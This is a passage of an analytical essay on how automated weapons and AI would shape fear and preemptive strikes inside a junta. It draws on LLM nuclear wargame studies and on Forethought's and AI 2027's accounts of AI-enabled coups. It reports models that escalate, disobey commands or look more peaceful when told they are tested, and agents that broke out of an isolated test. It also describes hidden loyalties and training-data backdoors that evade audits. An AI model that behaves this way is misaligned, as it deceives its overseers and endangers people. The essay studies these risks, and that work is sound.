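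A ruler could make his system wait for several signs of attack, as Perimeter did. If three unrelated signs each appeared by chance on one day in a hundred, all three would coincide on one day in a million. But in a palace they might well be related, since a single gas explosion could kill the ruler, cut his telephone line and set off the sensors. Nuclear explosions are also much easier to identify than murders, because few other events would trigger seismic, radiation and pressure sensors together. A drone coming through a window might look like many kinds of accident.

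Launch on warning would be even more dangerous. Suppose a ruler's sensors detect 99% of real attacks and give a false alarm on one night in a hundred, while a colleague attacks on one night in ten thousand. Only about one alarm in a hundred would be real, so a ruler who fired on every alarm would nearly always be attacking someone who had done nothing. Waiting until an attack has landed avoids most of these mistakes, but it works only if his machines can retaliate without him.

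Soviet officials had to switch Perimeter on. That may be reasonable between superpowers if a crisis usually builds up before an attack, but a ruler's colleague could strike when there was no sign of a crisis and the ruler's system was off. If the ruler leaves it on all the time, the cumulative risk of a false alarm keeps growing.

In a group of three, a member's machines also need a way to determine whom to punish if he is killed. If they attack both survivors, each colleague has a reason to keep him alive and to warn him about the other, but a foreign agent or an angry bodyguard could destroy the whole junta by killing one man. If they attack only the colleague who looks guilty, a clever murderer will frame the other.

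Retaliation fails if the attacker takes over the owner's drones or sends them a false signal that he is alive and well, because *q* is then zero no matter how many drones he had.

Automatic retaliation can deter a colleague only if she knows about it beforehand. Hoffman says that the United States knew nothing about Perimeter. Secrecy makes sense if the system was meant to calm Soviet leaders, but a secret system could not have deterred American ones. A ruler who wants to deter his colleagues has to tell them about the system and probably prove that it exists, but the proof may show them where the sensors are and how to fool the system.

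A system that automatically avenges a ruler's death also raises Jervis's problem of telling defence from offence, because its drones could just as easily attack for him while he is alive. His colleagues have the strongest reason to act against him while he is still building the system, because they can no longer remove him safely once it is finished.

Once rulers depend on retaliation, even purely defensive measures can cause alarm. A bunker, for example, also protects its owner from retaliation if she attacks. If a bunker cuts the chance of successful retaliation against her from 50% to 10%, her critical probability falls from 73% to 33% in the first column of the table. The superpowers had similar reasons for limiting missile defences.

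Reliable retaliation might also encourage bullying. Gavin points out that Schelling, known for his association with stable deterrence, was also advising President Kennedy on using nuclear weapons to pressure the Soviet Union. In a 1961 memo about Berlin, Schelling argued that the purpose of using them would be to raise the risk to the enemy, not to win the battle. A ruler who knew that none of her colleagues dared to start a war could demand control of the police ministry and hint that the dispute might escalate beyond anyone's control if they refused.

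### When machines react to each other

A retaliation system like Perimeter acts only after its owner is dead or cut off. Other automated forces might respond much earlier, to a vehicle that comes too close or a drone that strays over a wall, and a colleague's forces might then respond to them. Payne mentions warnings about this kind of danger from Paul Scharre, who worries about algorithms that act faster than people can deliberate, and James Johnson, who argues that shorter decision times and opaque machine reasoning could upset the careful signalling on which nuclear stability depends.

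Suppose that a false alarm makes one ruler's software launch ten drones. Her colleague's software responds with 20% more drones than it detects, hers does the same, and each response takes a second. After thirteen seconds, more than a hundred drones are responding to a single mistake, and neither ruler has had time to reach a telephone. If each side had responded with 20% fewer drones, the exchange would have died out after about eleven responses. As with the sensitivity of an alarm, neither ruler can see the setting in the other's program that decides the outcome. Each can test her own software, but not against the other's, since neither is likely to hand over her program.

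People can get into similar spirals. Paul Nitze, who served as US deputy secretary of defence, objected to Schelling's Berlin proposal for this reason. If one side used three nuclear weapons, he said, the other might use six and the first would reply with twelve, until somebody chose a first strike instead. But people would probably take much longer over each step, giving them time to lose their nerve or negotiate.

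The reply to this argument is that speed also helps the defender, and may help him more. Faster software does not shorten the 100 seconds or so that a drone might need to cross five kilometres of city. The attacker gains little from deciding quickly because she has usually made her decision well in advance. The defender gains a great deal, because human guards who need two minutes to understand what is happening will be too late, while automatic guns that react within a second have about 99 seconds left to shoot. Giving both sides fast machines could therefore remove much of the attacker's advantage over human guards.

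This argument is good when a modest number of drones has to cross a city. It is weaker if the drones are already parked outside the victim's window or there are enough of them to use up his ammunition. Most drone attacks in Sudan's war get through, so automatic defences would have to do far better than either army has there.

A ruler could let her guns fire automatically at anything that enters her compound, but require a person's approval before her drones attack anyone else. Retaliation has to be likely in order to deter, but it doesn't have to be quick. The delay is safe only if enough of her drones would survive a first strike, along with someone who can command them. Her colleagues would still have to take her word that the drones need approval.

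### Language models in simulated crises

A fixed rule can't distinguish a gas explosion from a bomb, so a ruler might prefer to leave the decision to an AI model that can weigh the evidence. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an early experiment that placed five language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text, in simulated conflicts among eight invented countries. All five were prone to sudden, unpredictable escalation, sometimes as far as nuclear weapons.

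In the most detailed study, Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear superpowers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both players announced their intentions, which they could lie about, and then chose one of 30 actions, from surrender to all-out nuclear war, without seeing the other's choice. At nuclear levels, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the simulation would escalate an action beyond what the player had chosen, and only that player knew it was an accident.

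Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games, but this may overstate actual use because he counts everything above a certain level, including some threats against cities. No model chose any of the eight concessions on offer. After a nuclear-level action, the rival backed down only 25% of the time. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because accidents escalated GPT-5.2's less extreme choices.

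Twelve of the games had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, after which whoever held more territory won. The other nine had only a 40-turn limit.

| Model | Games won without a deadline / with one | Average escalation level without a deadline / with one (1,000 is all-out nuclear war) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% / 33% | 187 / 198 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% / 75% | 78 / 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25% / 38% | 183 / 180 |

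GPT-5.2 changed most, crossing the tactical nuclear threshold in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. In one game it was losing on the final turn and reasoned that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was certain defeat. Players in a truel have a similar reason to shoot when they know which round is the last.

These deadlines limited the number of turns, not the time a model had to think, so the results are weak evidence about the effects of machine speed. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, and Payne accepts that he can't fully separate the two effects. In *The Prompt War* (Chupilkin, 2025), an earlier experiment with older models, a closing window of opportunity significantly affected the models' willingness to invade in only two of five scenarios, one of which was a preemptive war.

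One of Payne's scenarios resembles the fear inside a junta. He told both players that the enemy was about to launch a surprise nuclear attack, that whoever struck first would probably survive and dominate, and that hesitation meant annihilation. In one game, Gemini launched an all-out strike by the fourth turn. In another, Claude began by returning its forces to their starting positions, on the grounds that the intelligence might be wrong and acting on it could itself start the war. It later escalated gradually and won. A player who believed the instructions should strike, so the scenario mostly tests whether a model questions what it has been told. The scoring also rewarded aggression, because territory went to whichever side escalated further.

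Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, used a much simpler game that looks more like a junta. In each round every player chose to attack or do nothing, and the game ended as soon as anyone attacked. Four models played 320 games in four versions:

| Version | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown number of rounds | 65% |
| Three players, unknown number of rounds | 81.3% |
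| Two players who know there are ten rounds | 100% |
| Two players who can send each other messages | 42.5% |

Adding a third player would make war more likely even if no one became more frightened, because one more person might start it. If each player independently had a 41% chance of attacking, war would break out in about 65% of games with two players and 79% with three. However, players cited vulnerability and preemption more in their written reasons when there were three of them, so fear may account for some of the rise.

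Chupilkin's game also tests greed more than fear. The instructions ranked attacking a peaceful rival above mutual peace, so a player had a reason to attack even if it was sure the other was harmless. Most members of a junta, however, might rather keep their colleagues than attack them. Messages reduced the number of wars even though promises were not binding.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), models seemed much less prone to escalate than in Payne's study. Eight models were asked to recommend an action in 151 expert-written scenarios, with variations, and gave about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, they recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of answers and threatening to use them in 8% to 22%. Both studies tested GPT-5.2.

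Some of this gap comes from counting games instead of answers. If two players each had a 2% chance of using a nuclear weapon on any turn, at least one of them would do so in 48% of sixteen-turn games. The rest may come from differences in the task, since Jensen and colleagues had no opponent, no score and no losing position. The models they tested also gave inconsistent answers. When the researchers asked each question five times, all five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. A ruler who tested her software once would learn little about what it would do the next time.

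Small changes in wording matter too. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that all of Payne's games were in English. According to Jensen and colleagues, that study found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when asked to reason in Japanese. A ruler also cannot assume that such a model would obey her. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes simulations in which models disobeyed their supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes.

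These models had nothing to lose and controlled no real weapons. They may also have behaved differently because they could tell that they were being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate how willing they were to start a war, from 0 to 100. The average was about 21, but it fell to 7 when he added a sentence telling them that he was testing their alignment with human values. All 20 models gave lower ratings. A ruler could therefore find her command software cautious in thorough tests and still not know how it would react to a colleague's drones.

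## Forethought's account of coups with military AI

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a Forethought report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), makes the fullest case that one person could seize a state without human supporters once AI systems control armies.

Forethought's researchers have in mind AI that outperforms the best human experts at hacking, weapons design and strategic planning, and that can run robots good enough to replace soldiers completely. AI was far from that level when they wrote in April 2025, but they noted that many AI researchers and company leaders thought it could plausibly reach it within five or ten years.

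Davidson and colleagues say people's reluctance to follow illegal orders has been a crucial check on power throughout history, and robots that simply obeyed would remove it. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* extends the argument to officials, because once AI does their work, nobody is left to refuse or delay an unlawful order.

### Three risk factors

The most obvious risk is an AI workforce that openly obeys one leader. A head of state who formally commands the armed forces can argue that military AI should obey him. Today's military AI follows instructions and leaves questions of law to its operators, so he would only be asking to keep the current arrangement. In a war, few people might have time to object.

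An AI system could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve the institution that uses it while working for someone else. Davidson and colleagues think the most likely beneficiary is the head of a leading AI company. He could order his AI systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and that generation could do the same to its successors, until one generation designed weapons for the army. In 2025 they thought it would be very difficult to give a prominent system a hidden loyalty without anyone noticing.

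Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to much stronger AI than anyone else. If AI became as efficient as the human brain, a leading company could run between a million and ten billion copies by 2030, and each might do a month's or even a year's thinking in a day. Thinking that fast could shorten both the planning of an attack and the attack itself, but it wouldn't speed up physical transport, such as the drive Ukraine's trucks made to Siberia.

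Each risk factor makes the others worse. For example, a company head with exclusive access to the best AI could give military AI loyalties that outside inspectors, with weaker tools, would miss.

Automated forces that are openly loyal to one co-ruler need not alarm the others. If each ruler has a separate force, everyone expects the palace guard's robots to obey the guard commander. The rulers would have more to fear from a shared force that obeyed only one of them, or from one ruler's robots secretly obeying another.

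### Four routes inside a ruling group

Davidson and colleagues describe four ways to stage a coup with military AI. In most of their scenarios, one plotter acts against a whole state, such as a president who hacks the army's robots and disbands the legislature. A member of a junta has only two or three people to overcome, but they command forces of their own and watch him closely. The table adapts the four ways to his position, and its entries are inferences, not Davidson and colleagues' findings.

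| Route | What he needs beforehand | What his colleagues might notice | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed command structure | The final say over a shared force | The rule that gives him the final say | Seconds after his order |
| Hidden loyalty | Help from someone who builds the machines | Very little, unless they can inspect how the supplier trained the AI | Seconds, on a day he chooses |
| Hacking | Unknown flaws in his colleagues' systems | Failed break-ins, but not flaws he has found and kept to himself | Seconds to hours |
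| Rapid secret build-up | Factories, materials and AI that can design weapons | Deliveries, power use and new buildings | Months to build, minutes to use |

A flawed command structure is the easiest of these to see. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson describes how a president might create one in public, by insisting during a confrontation with China that military robots must obey the commander-in-chief. Members of a junta would immediately ask whose orders the machines follow when two rulers disagree. They might still give the chairman the last word in an emergency, because someone has to have it. Once that rule took effect, he could remove them with a single order, so they would have a reason to act against him before then.

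A ruler would find it harder than the head of an AI company to arrange a hidden loyalty, because the ruler would need a programmer to plant it. He would have to recruit very few people, and could do so long before the attack, but he could not easily check their work, and the robots might be loyal to the programmer instead. The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, raised the related worry that anyone who has trained an AI to conceal its goals should wonder whether it is concealing others from him. Davidson replied that a company could have much better private tests than any outsider. A general who buys his robots from that company would not have those tests.

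Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish simple backdoors, which are already feasible, from elaborate hidden loyalties, which they think current models lack the awareness and independence to carry out. A backdoor makes a system misbehave when it meets a particular trigger. They cite research in which 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant one in models of every size tested. They also warn that someone could train autonomous weapons to spare targets that display a certain visual marker. A ruler whose men wore that marker could send them past a colleague's guard robots without commanding the robots.

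In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that outside testers missed a loyalty planted in small models when they did not know whom it favoured, and did only modestly better when they knew. Checks of the training data caught it. In a junta of three, each ruler has an advantage, with only two people to suspect. But knowing the suspects seems to help much less than seeing the data, so the rulers would need a supplier willing to open its records to all three.

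The secret build-up is the slowest route. Davidson and colleagues suggest that a head of state might assemble a personal guard by abusing ordinary purchasing procedures, or that the owner of factories making general-purpose robots might convert them to weapons. With no human workers, nobody would be there to raise the alarm. The other rulers' ability to respond depends on how often they inspect. In the 3-4-5 junta, suppose the guard commander's robots doubled every month. His 3 units would match the other two rulers' combined 9 after about seven weeks, so an inspection every three months could come too late. Rulers who suspected a build-up would have a reason to attack him early, even if he was only replacing old machines.

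### Hacking as a disarming strike

Someone who hacks a colleague's drone, rather than bombing it, may be able to turn it against its owner. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes this point about foreign enemies, who can use a cyber-attack both to disable a country's military power and to take control of it. Davidson and colleagues expect an attacker to switch off some machines and use the rest.

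Capturing a machine shifts the balance by two, because the victim loses one and the attacker gains one. The table shows how many units each member of the 3-4-5 junta would have to destroy or capture to outnumber both colleagues combined, assuming that all machines fight equally well and that the larger force wins.

| Attacker | Own power | Others' combined power | Must destroy | Or must capture |
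|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army chief | 5 | 7 | more than 2 | more than 1 |
| Interior minister | 4 | 8 | more than 4 | more than 2 |
| Guard commander | 3 | 9 | more than 6 | more than 3 |

The guard commander would have to destroy two-thirds of his colleagues' machines, but if he captured machines instead, he would need only a third. Hacking therefore helps the weakest ruler most, provided he is the best at it. He may need even fewer, since the most useful machines to capture are the few posted outside his colleagues' bedrooms.

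Hacking also creates pressure to act soon. A ruler who has found a flaw in his colleagues' robots loses his advantage once they install an update that fixes it or find the same flaw in his robots, so he may feel he has to decide quickly whether to attack, even if he had no plan to. His colleagues can't see that he has found the flaw, so they may have no warning before he uses it, and he can't be sure they haven't found one too.

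A general who plans to hack a colleague's forces can't safely rehearse. He can learn something about bombing a colleague's drones by bombing a spare one on a test range, but trying out a break-in on the colleague's live systems may give it away. Some of the machines might ignore the false orders, and he wouldn't know which until the attack. A software attack is also harder to trace than an attack by drones that fly from a known hangar. If the minister's automated guards suddenly shoot her, the guard commander may not know whether to blame the army chief or a foreign government.

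Davidson and colleagues think an attacker could capture many systems at once because AI from a single developer might have designed most of them and reused the same software. Buying from several suppliers would reduce this risk. Suppose one of three rulers has a 30% chance of breaking into any one supplier's machines. If his two fellow rulers use the same supplier, he has a 30% chance of disarming both. If they use different suppliers, and the two attempts succeed or fail independently, that chance falls to 9%. He would also have a 42% chance of disarming only one and then facing the other, who would be on guard. This should discourage a ruler who needs to disarm both, but one who only wants to remove a particular colleague still has a 30% chance of disarming him.

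The hacking route came to look more plausible in 2026, when Anthropic developed Claude Mythos Preview and restricted access to it because of what it could do. Britain's AI Security Institute found that it could discover and exploit software flaws on its own and carry out multi-stage attacks. With such a model, a small group could do damage that used to require a large team of experts. Anthropic gave some companies that run important software early access so that they could repair their systems before others had similar tools. This helped defenders, but it also let one company decide who could defend themselves first. In a junta, the ruler who handled the state's contract with such a company could fix the flaws in his own machines but not those in his colleagues'.

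Finding flaws in ordinary software is much easier than commanding a robot army, and no such army exists yet. For now, a plotter with a model that can find those flaws would be more likely to take control of telephones, cameras and door locks, or the AI that advises his colleagues. In one of Davidson and colleagues' scenarios, conspirators hack an advice system that most officers use, and it tells all of them at once that the coup has the army's support. Chun needed a night of telephone calls and a captured headquarters to create that impression in Seoul. A ruler who controlled his colleagues' AI adviser could also have it tell each of them that another was about to attack.

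### Whether spreading control makes rulers safer

Davidson and colleagues recommend that no single person should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. They suggest two ways to prevent this. Junior officers could each command a small group of machines, so a general would have to go through them to use a large force. Alternatively, large groups of machines could act together under joint authorisation, with more approvals for bigger decisions and perhaps a court that could veto unlawful orders.

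It is hard to say how much is "enough". Davidson and colleagues point out that a few battalions have sometimes carried out a coup when they could stop the rest of the army from intervening. Davidson told AXRP that 10% of an automated force might be enough if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. By that measure, if three rulers divided the machines equally, each ruler's third would break the rule.

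Suppose each ruler has a 5% chance in any year of being willing to strike, independently of the others:

- If one ruler commands everything, the danger is 5%.
- If three rulers each have enough machines to succeed alone, the chance that at least one is willing to strike rises to about 14%.
- If none can succeed without a willing partner, it falls to about 0.7%.

Dividing control can nearly triple the danger or almost remove it, depending on whether each share is large enough to use alone. These figures don't account for fear among the rulers. If three rulers can each strike alone, their fear of one another would push the 14% higher. A sole commander has no rival to fear, but the others have no protection from him.

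Whether a ruler commands enough of the force to win depends partly on what the uninvolved machines do. A ruler with a third of the force can win if the rest stand idle, but will probably lose if they defend the victim at once. Setting uninvolved machines to stand idle would therefore let a small force win, though engineers might choose that setting because it looks cautious. Machines that intervene by themselves could act on false alarms, as any automatic retaliation system could.

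If junior officers command the machines, a plotter again has to recruit people. Suppose twenty officers each command 5% of the force, and each one a plotter approaches has a 5% chance of exposing him. If he needs a tenth of the machines, he approaches two officers and the plot stays secret 90% of the time. If he needs half, he approaches ten and it stays secret 60% of the time. This safeguard is therefore also weaker if the other machines would stand idle, because the plotter would need fewer of them. It also slows the army down, so a government that feared invasion would be tempted to drop it. No ruler would want to go first, because handing his machines to independent-minded officers while his colleagues kept theirs would leave him exposed.

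Joint authorisation avoids this problem if the rulers share one force, though how well it works depends largely on the voting rule and on whether each ruler can see the record of orders. Davidson and colleagues hope that people who don't know which of them will get the chance to seize power will all agree to prevent it. Three rulers of similar strength are close to that position, but an army chief with 8 units against his colleagues' 7 has a better idea of who would get the chance, and he could refuse to agree.

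Members of a junta could use two of the other proposals against each other. Davidson and colleagues want autonomous weapons to have a remote off-switch that people control and that does not depend on the AI's judgement. Whoever held the switch for a colleague's machines could carry out an almost perfect disarming strike. A switch that stopped every machine in the capital at once would be safer, because anyone who used it would lose his own machines too, but the advantage would then go to the ruler with the most armed men. Davidson has also suggested putting AI from two companies in each robot, one to control it and the other to shut it down if necessary. The second company, or a ruler with influence over it, could then disable the robots guarding someone who had done nothing wrong.

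Davidson and colleagues propose that AI systems should obey the law and refuse to help with coups, and a junta could adapt this quite easily. They admit that the rule is hard to specify when authorities disagree about what is legal, but three rulers need only a much narrower one, that no machine may harm any of three named people. To enforce it, the rulers could borrow a further suggestion, the digital fingerprint, which is a short code calculated from the software that changes if anyone alters the program. Each ruler could keep a copy and regularly compare it with the machines. This would partly solve the problem of alarms whose sensitivity nobody else can see, because the rulers could inspect the program once and then check that it had not changed. It would not reveal a hidden loyalty that they had missed in the first inspection.

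### Whether the machines would obey

All four routes assume the machines do what the plotter wants. Davidson accepts that they might not, but doesn't think this removes the danger. A president who knew his AI was unreliable would be foolish to give it an army, but one who wrongly believed it was loyal might stage a successful coup and then lose power to the AI.

Events in 2026 gave rulers some reason for doubt. In July, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 agents had taken part. Some of the language models in the nuclear experiments also behaved inconsistently or disobeyed orders.

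This evidence concerns software agents and language models. A drone that flies to a fixed point is more predictable, but somebody has to choose the point. A ruler who leaves more judgement to her machines needs fewer people but can be less sure what the machines will do. The plotter in Forethought's account needs machines that can use a soldier's judgement about everything except whether to obey him.

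To see how much this doubt matters, take the earlier example in which ruling alone is worth 100, sharing power 99 and dying 0. Suppose that a first strike works 90% of the time if the attacker's machines obey and never if they don't, and that both rulers' machines are equally reliable.

| Chance that the machines obey | Chance that a first strike succeeds | Critical probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 18% |
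| 90% | 81% | 37% |
| 70% | 63% | 73% |

A ruler who thinks there is a 30% chance that her colleague is about to attack would strike in the first row and wait in the other two. A small doubt about her own machines is enough to make her wait.

Doubts about her colleague's machines have the opposite effect. If those machines might attack without orders, she has reason to fear an attack even if she trusts him completely. Schelling's model allowed for such mistaken launches. The risk of a mistake would have to be large to bring her total suspicion above 37% in the second row. That risk would matter more if her own machines seemed reliable and his did not.

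A ruler's opinion of her machines restrains her, but that opinion may be wrong. Her machines may have passed every test, but Chupilkin's models also seemed more peaceful when they knew about the test. A sales team is unlikely to emphasize such findings. Two rulers who both trusted unreliable machines would behave as in the first row and fail as often as in the third.

### How soon such forces could exist

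Davidson has serious doubts about parts of his own account. He told AXRP that an army of identical robot soldiers was a simplification. A real automated army would have hundreds of different AI systems running hundreds of kinds of equipment, and it might be very hard to give one company secret control of them all. Military contractors might spot the flaws, and armed forces already look out for foreign sabotage. A company would also have to worry that somebody would test a stored copy of its AI years later and discover its secret loyalty. Davidson put the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at roughly 10%, a number he called "very made up".

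Others object to the whole style of argument. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* dismisses AI 2027, a similar scenario, as a "speculative smorgasbord of national security concerns". It does not criticize the Forethought report, but the complaint partly applies, because none of the report's four routes to a coup has ever happened. The report's invented scenarios show that such a coup is conceivable, but they are not evidence that it is likely.

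These doubts are strongest for a plot against a large state with a professional army. A junta member needs to overcome only the guards of two people, perhaps a few dozen robots each, rather than control hundreds of weapon systems. Rulers who worry about disloyal bodyguards might buy such robots long before their armies could do without soldiers. In that case, the army would still be human after an attack, and its officers would have to decide, as they did in Seoul, whether to follow the survivor.

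## The committee that controls a superintelligence in the AI 2027 scenario

Forethought's researchers think that no single person should be able to direct enough military AI to seize power. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of powerful people who try to share control of an AI in that spirit. It is a forecast written as a story about an invented American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, whose AI systems overtake people at almost everything. In one of its two endings, AI kills nearly everybody. In the other, the slowdown ending, a committee of executives and officials controls a superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than the best people in every field.

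The scenario is an argument that one course of events is plausible. Its events are invented, so they are not evidence of how such a committee would behave. Readers can check whether each step follows from the last, and whether real rulers in similar positions have acted similarly.

### The committee and its rules

In the autumn of 2027, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their best model, Agent-4, is working against them. An Oversight Committee, created by an amendment to a government contract, votes 6–4 to slow down. The President then uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the advanced AI projects of five rival companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. The rivals' leaders cooperate because they get a place in the new structure. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%.

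The enlarged committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President. Its members share one AI, so whoever gained sole control of it could disarm all the others at once. Sudan's two generals, by contrast, each had an army. The President also commands soldiers, and none of the executives do.

The AI's behaviour depends on its "Spec", a document of goals and rules that its developers train it to follow. The original Spec is vague about whose orders count, but seems to put the company's leaders at the top. The committee adopts four rules:

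1. Nobody may change the Spec without the approval of the full committee.
2. Orders that the committee has formally approved outrank orders from individual project leaders, which outrank everyone else's.
3. The AI should not help with any unapproved attempt to change the goals of future AIs.
4. All members, their staff and their AI assistants can read the logs of everyone's interactions with the models. Consumers' conversations are exempt.

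The third rule is meant to stop a chief executive from ordering the AI to make its successors secretly loyal to him, a route to seizing power that Forethought's researchers also describe. Kokotajlo and colleagues add in their appendix on power grabs that such an order would probably be legal, so an AI trained to obey the law might still follow it.

If two project leaders give opposite orders and the committee hasn't voted, the ranking of orders doesn't settle which one the AI should follow, because both have the same rank. The AI might follow whichever order reaches it first, which would reward haste in a crisis.

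### "We have to act before he does"

Before the committee adopts these rules, a few members fantasise about taking over the world. Kokotajlo and colleagues add that such people don't describe it that way even to themselves. An executive tells himself that the longer he delays, the likelier the President is to make the AIs personally loyal to him, and concludes, "We have to act before he does." The President tells himself that the AIs are getting smarter every day under the control of an unelected chief executive.

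The President and the executive suspect each other as Schelling's householder and burglar do. Neither needs any sign of a plot, because the other's ability to act is enough. If the President issued his order, he would confirm the executive's suspicion, and a move by the executive would confirm the President's. The executive's motive is mostly preemptive, since he fears something the President might do at any moment. The President's motive is more preventive, since he expects his rival's AIs to grow stronger.

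Both men may also be making excuses. AI 2027 presents these thoughts as the way ambitious people justify themselves, but an honest, frightened member would think the same thing. Reassurance would help only with the frightened member. The executive also tells himself that he will work out the rest later, so he could seize power without deciding to become a dictator.

A first strike here need not involve violence, since it consists of changing whom the AI obeys. This might make a strike easier to attempt, because a member who wrongly suspected a colleague would take away his influence but not his life. Waiting would also be less frightening if the losers could expect a comfortable retirement, but nobody could hold the winner to a promise of one after the takeover.

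The scenario cites one real document, an email that became public through a lawsuit. In it, Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, told his partners Elon Musk and Sam Altman that they should not organise the company so that one of them could make himself a dictator. The email shows that people building advanced AI have worried about one another seizing power, but not that any of them considered striking first.

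### Why nobody acts

In the story, nobody seizes control of the AI at this stage. The table lists the reasons Kokotajlo and colleagues give, with an assessment of when each would no longer hold.

| Reason | When it would stop working |
|---|---|
| Some members aren't ruthless enough | When a decent member becomes frightened |
| The ruthless ones fear that their allies will lose their nerve and betray them | When a plotter no longer needs allies |
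| They fear that the AIs will betray them | When they trust the AIs, rightly or wrongly |
| They would rather not deceive the safety researchers who are trying to save their lives | When the researchers' work is finished |
| The current model reasons in plain English, so a hidden loyalty would be hard to disguise | When a newer model's reasoning becomes unreadable |

The last reason is the strongest, but it holds for only a few months. The committee sets its rules in November 2027. By February 2028, people can no longer follow the reasoning of its newest model, Safer-3, and rely on the older Safer-2 to check it. Safer-4 follows in April, with safety tests written mostly by AIs. A member who foresaw this would have a preventive reason to act in January, while people could still catch his rivals but might also catch him, or to be ready to act in April.

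In the scenario, the would-be plotters decide to wait for a better opportunity. Kokotajlo and colleagues write in a later appendix that the committee must eventually either surrender its power to democratic institutions or use it to end democracy, "possibly after having purged some of its members". Since Safer-4 would have foreseen this, they think the main power struggle would probably have taken place in 2028. For that year, the story shows only an argument about who may use the AI for campaign advice.

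The committee also stays peaceful partly because Kokotajlo and colleagues wanted a good outcome. They explain in a footnote that the slowdown ending was harder to write than the other because they were trying to reach such an outcome from a difficult starting point. They state elsewhere that the ending is not a recommendation.

### What shared logs can do

A plotter with an obedient AI may not need officers, but he must ask the AI for help. If other people read his requests, each one could expose him, as each recruit could have exposed the plot against Beria. If he makes twenty requests and readers have an independent 5% chance of recognising each one as suspicious, they have a 64% chance of catching him.

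The logs also prevent committee members, who support different candidates in the 2028 election, from secretly getting campaign help from Safer-3, which could be the best campaign adviser in the world. The members eventually agree to give both major parties the same access, partly from principle and partly because any member could go to the press.

The threat of publicity protects committee members because Congress, the courts and voters can still punish the committee. Members of a junta have no such protection, so the committee resembles a junta only loosely while those institutions keep their power. The resemblance grows as AI takes over the government and the army.

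Logs can also alarm the people who read them. Suppose a member thinks there is a 5% chance that a colleague is plotting. Suppose also that a plotter leaves a suspicious entry in the log 80% of the time, and that an innocent person does so 10% of the time, perhaps by asking how the committee would cope if somebody tried to seize the AI. A suspicious entry would then raise the member's estimate to about 30%.

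- If she finds nothing suspicious, her estimate falls to about 1%.
- If she finds a suspicious entry, it rises to about 30%.

Reading the logs usually reassures her. But at the critical probability of 18% from the earlier example of fast strikes, a suspicious entry would lead her to strike even though her colleague is probably innocent. He can guess how the entry looks to her, so he has a new reason to fear her. A real plotter who knows that people will read his request has to act before they do.

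Her incentive to strike depends largely on whether she has a milder option. The log gives every member the same evidence, so she can ask the committee to suspend her colleague's access during an investigation and restore it if he is innocent. Beria's colleagues believed that even a vote to demote him would lead to their arrest. A President can respond to a vote with arrests, but an executive with no guards can't.

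The logs don't cover every conversation, since members can talk in person or use a model outside the project. Kokotajlo and colleagues consider the exemption for consumers harmless because consumers don't yet have the most powerful models. In the scenario, however, the committee's project releases a smaller but still superhuman Safer-4 to the public in May 2028. Unless the committee changed the rule, a member could then plot through an ordinary consumer account.

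### How many people should have to agree

Joint authorisation removes the advantage of speed, because an AI that could act in seconds has to wait for people to vote. Suppose the committee has fifteen members, each with a 10% chance of being willing to misuse the AI to seize power.

| Who can direct the AI | Chance that enough members are willing |
|---|---|
| Any one member | 79% |
| Any eight members, if each decides independently | about 0.003% |
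| Any eight members, if the President and five allies always vote together | about 2% |

Joint authorisation is very effective if members decide independently. It is hundreds of times weaker if six of them follow one leader, who then needs only two more votes. Members of a real committee would have ties to parties and employers, as well as old debts, and they might all take advice from the AI they are supposed to control.

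A majority can still remove a minority, as in the earlier model of a three-person junta. If the committee can expel members by a simple majority, eight of the fifteen can remove the other seven. Five of the eight can then remove three, three of the five can remove two, and two of the three can remove the last, so four votes would reduce the committee to two people. The requirement that the "full" committee approve changes to the Spec would then protect nobody, because those two would be the full committee. Members might refuse to join the first vote for fear of being expelled next, but only if they think that far ahead.

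Requiring unanimity protects minorities better but creates other problems. If the Spec contains a clause that favours one member, he can veto any attempt to fix it. If one member dies, nobody can approve anything until the others agree on how to replace him. That deadlock gives everyone a reason to keep him alive, as automatic retaliation would, but a President with soldiers might be content with a paralysed AI.

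### Two-person rules and coded locks on nuclear weapons

Nuclear forces have used joint authorisation for decades. Under a two-person rule, nobody may handle or launch a weapon alone. In an American Minuteman missile control centre, two officers must turn their keys at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. A second crew in another centre normally has to do the same before the missiles launch.

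A coded lock inside a weapon, which Americans call a permissive action link, prevents the weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. The United States began fitting these locks in the 1960s, partly because it kept weapons on allies' territory and wanted to be sure nobody there could use them without its permission. Many versions disable the weapon after several wrong codes.

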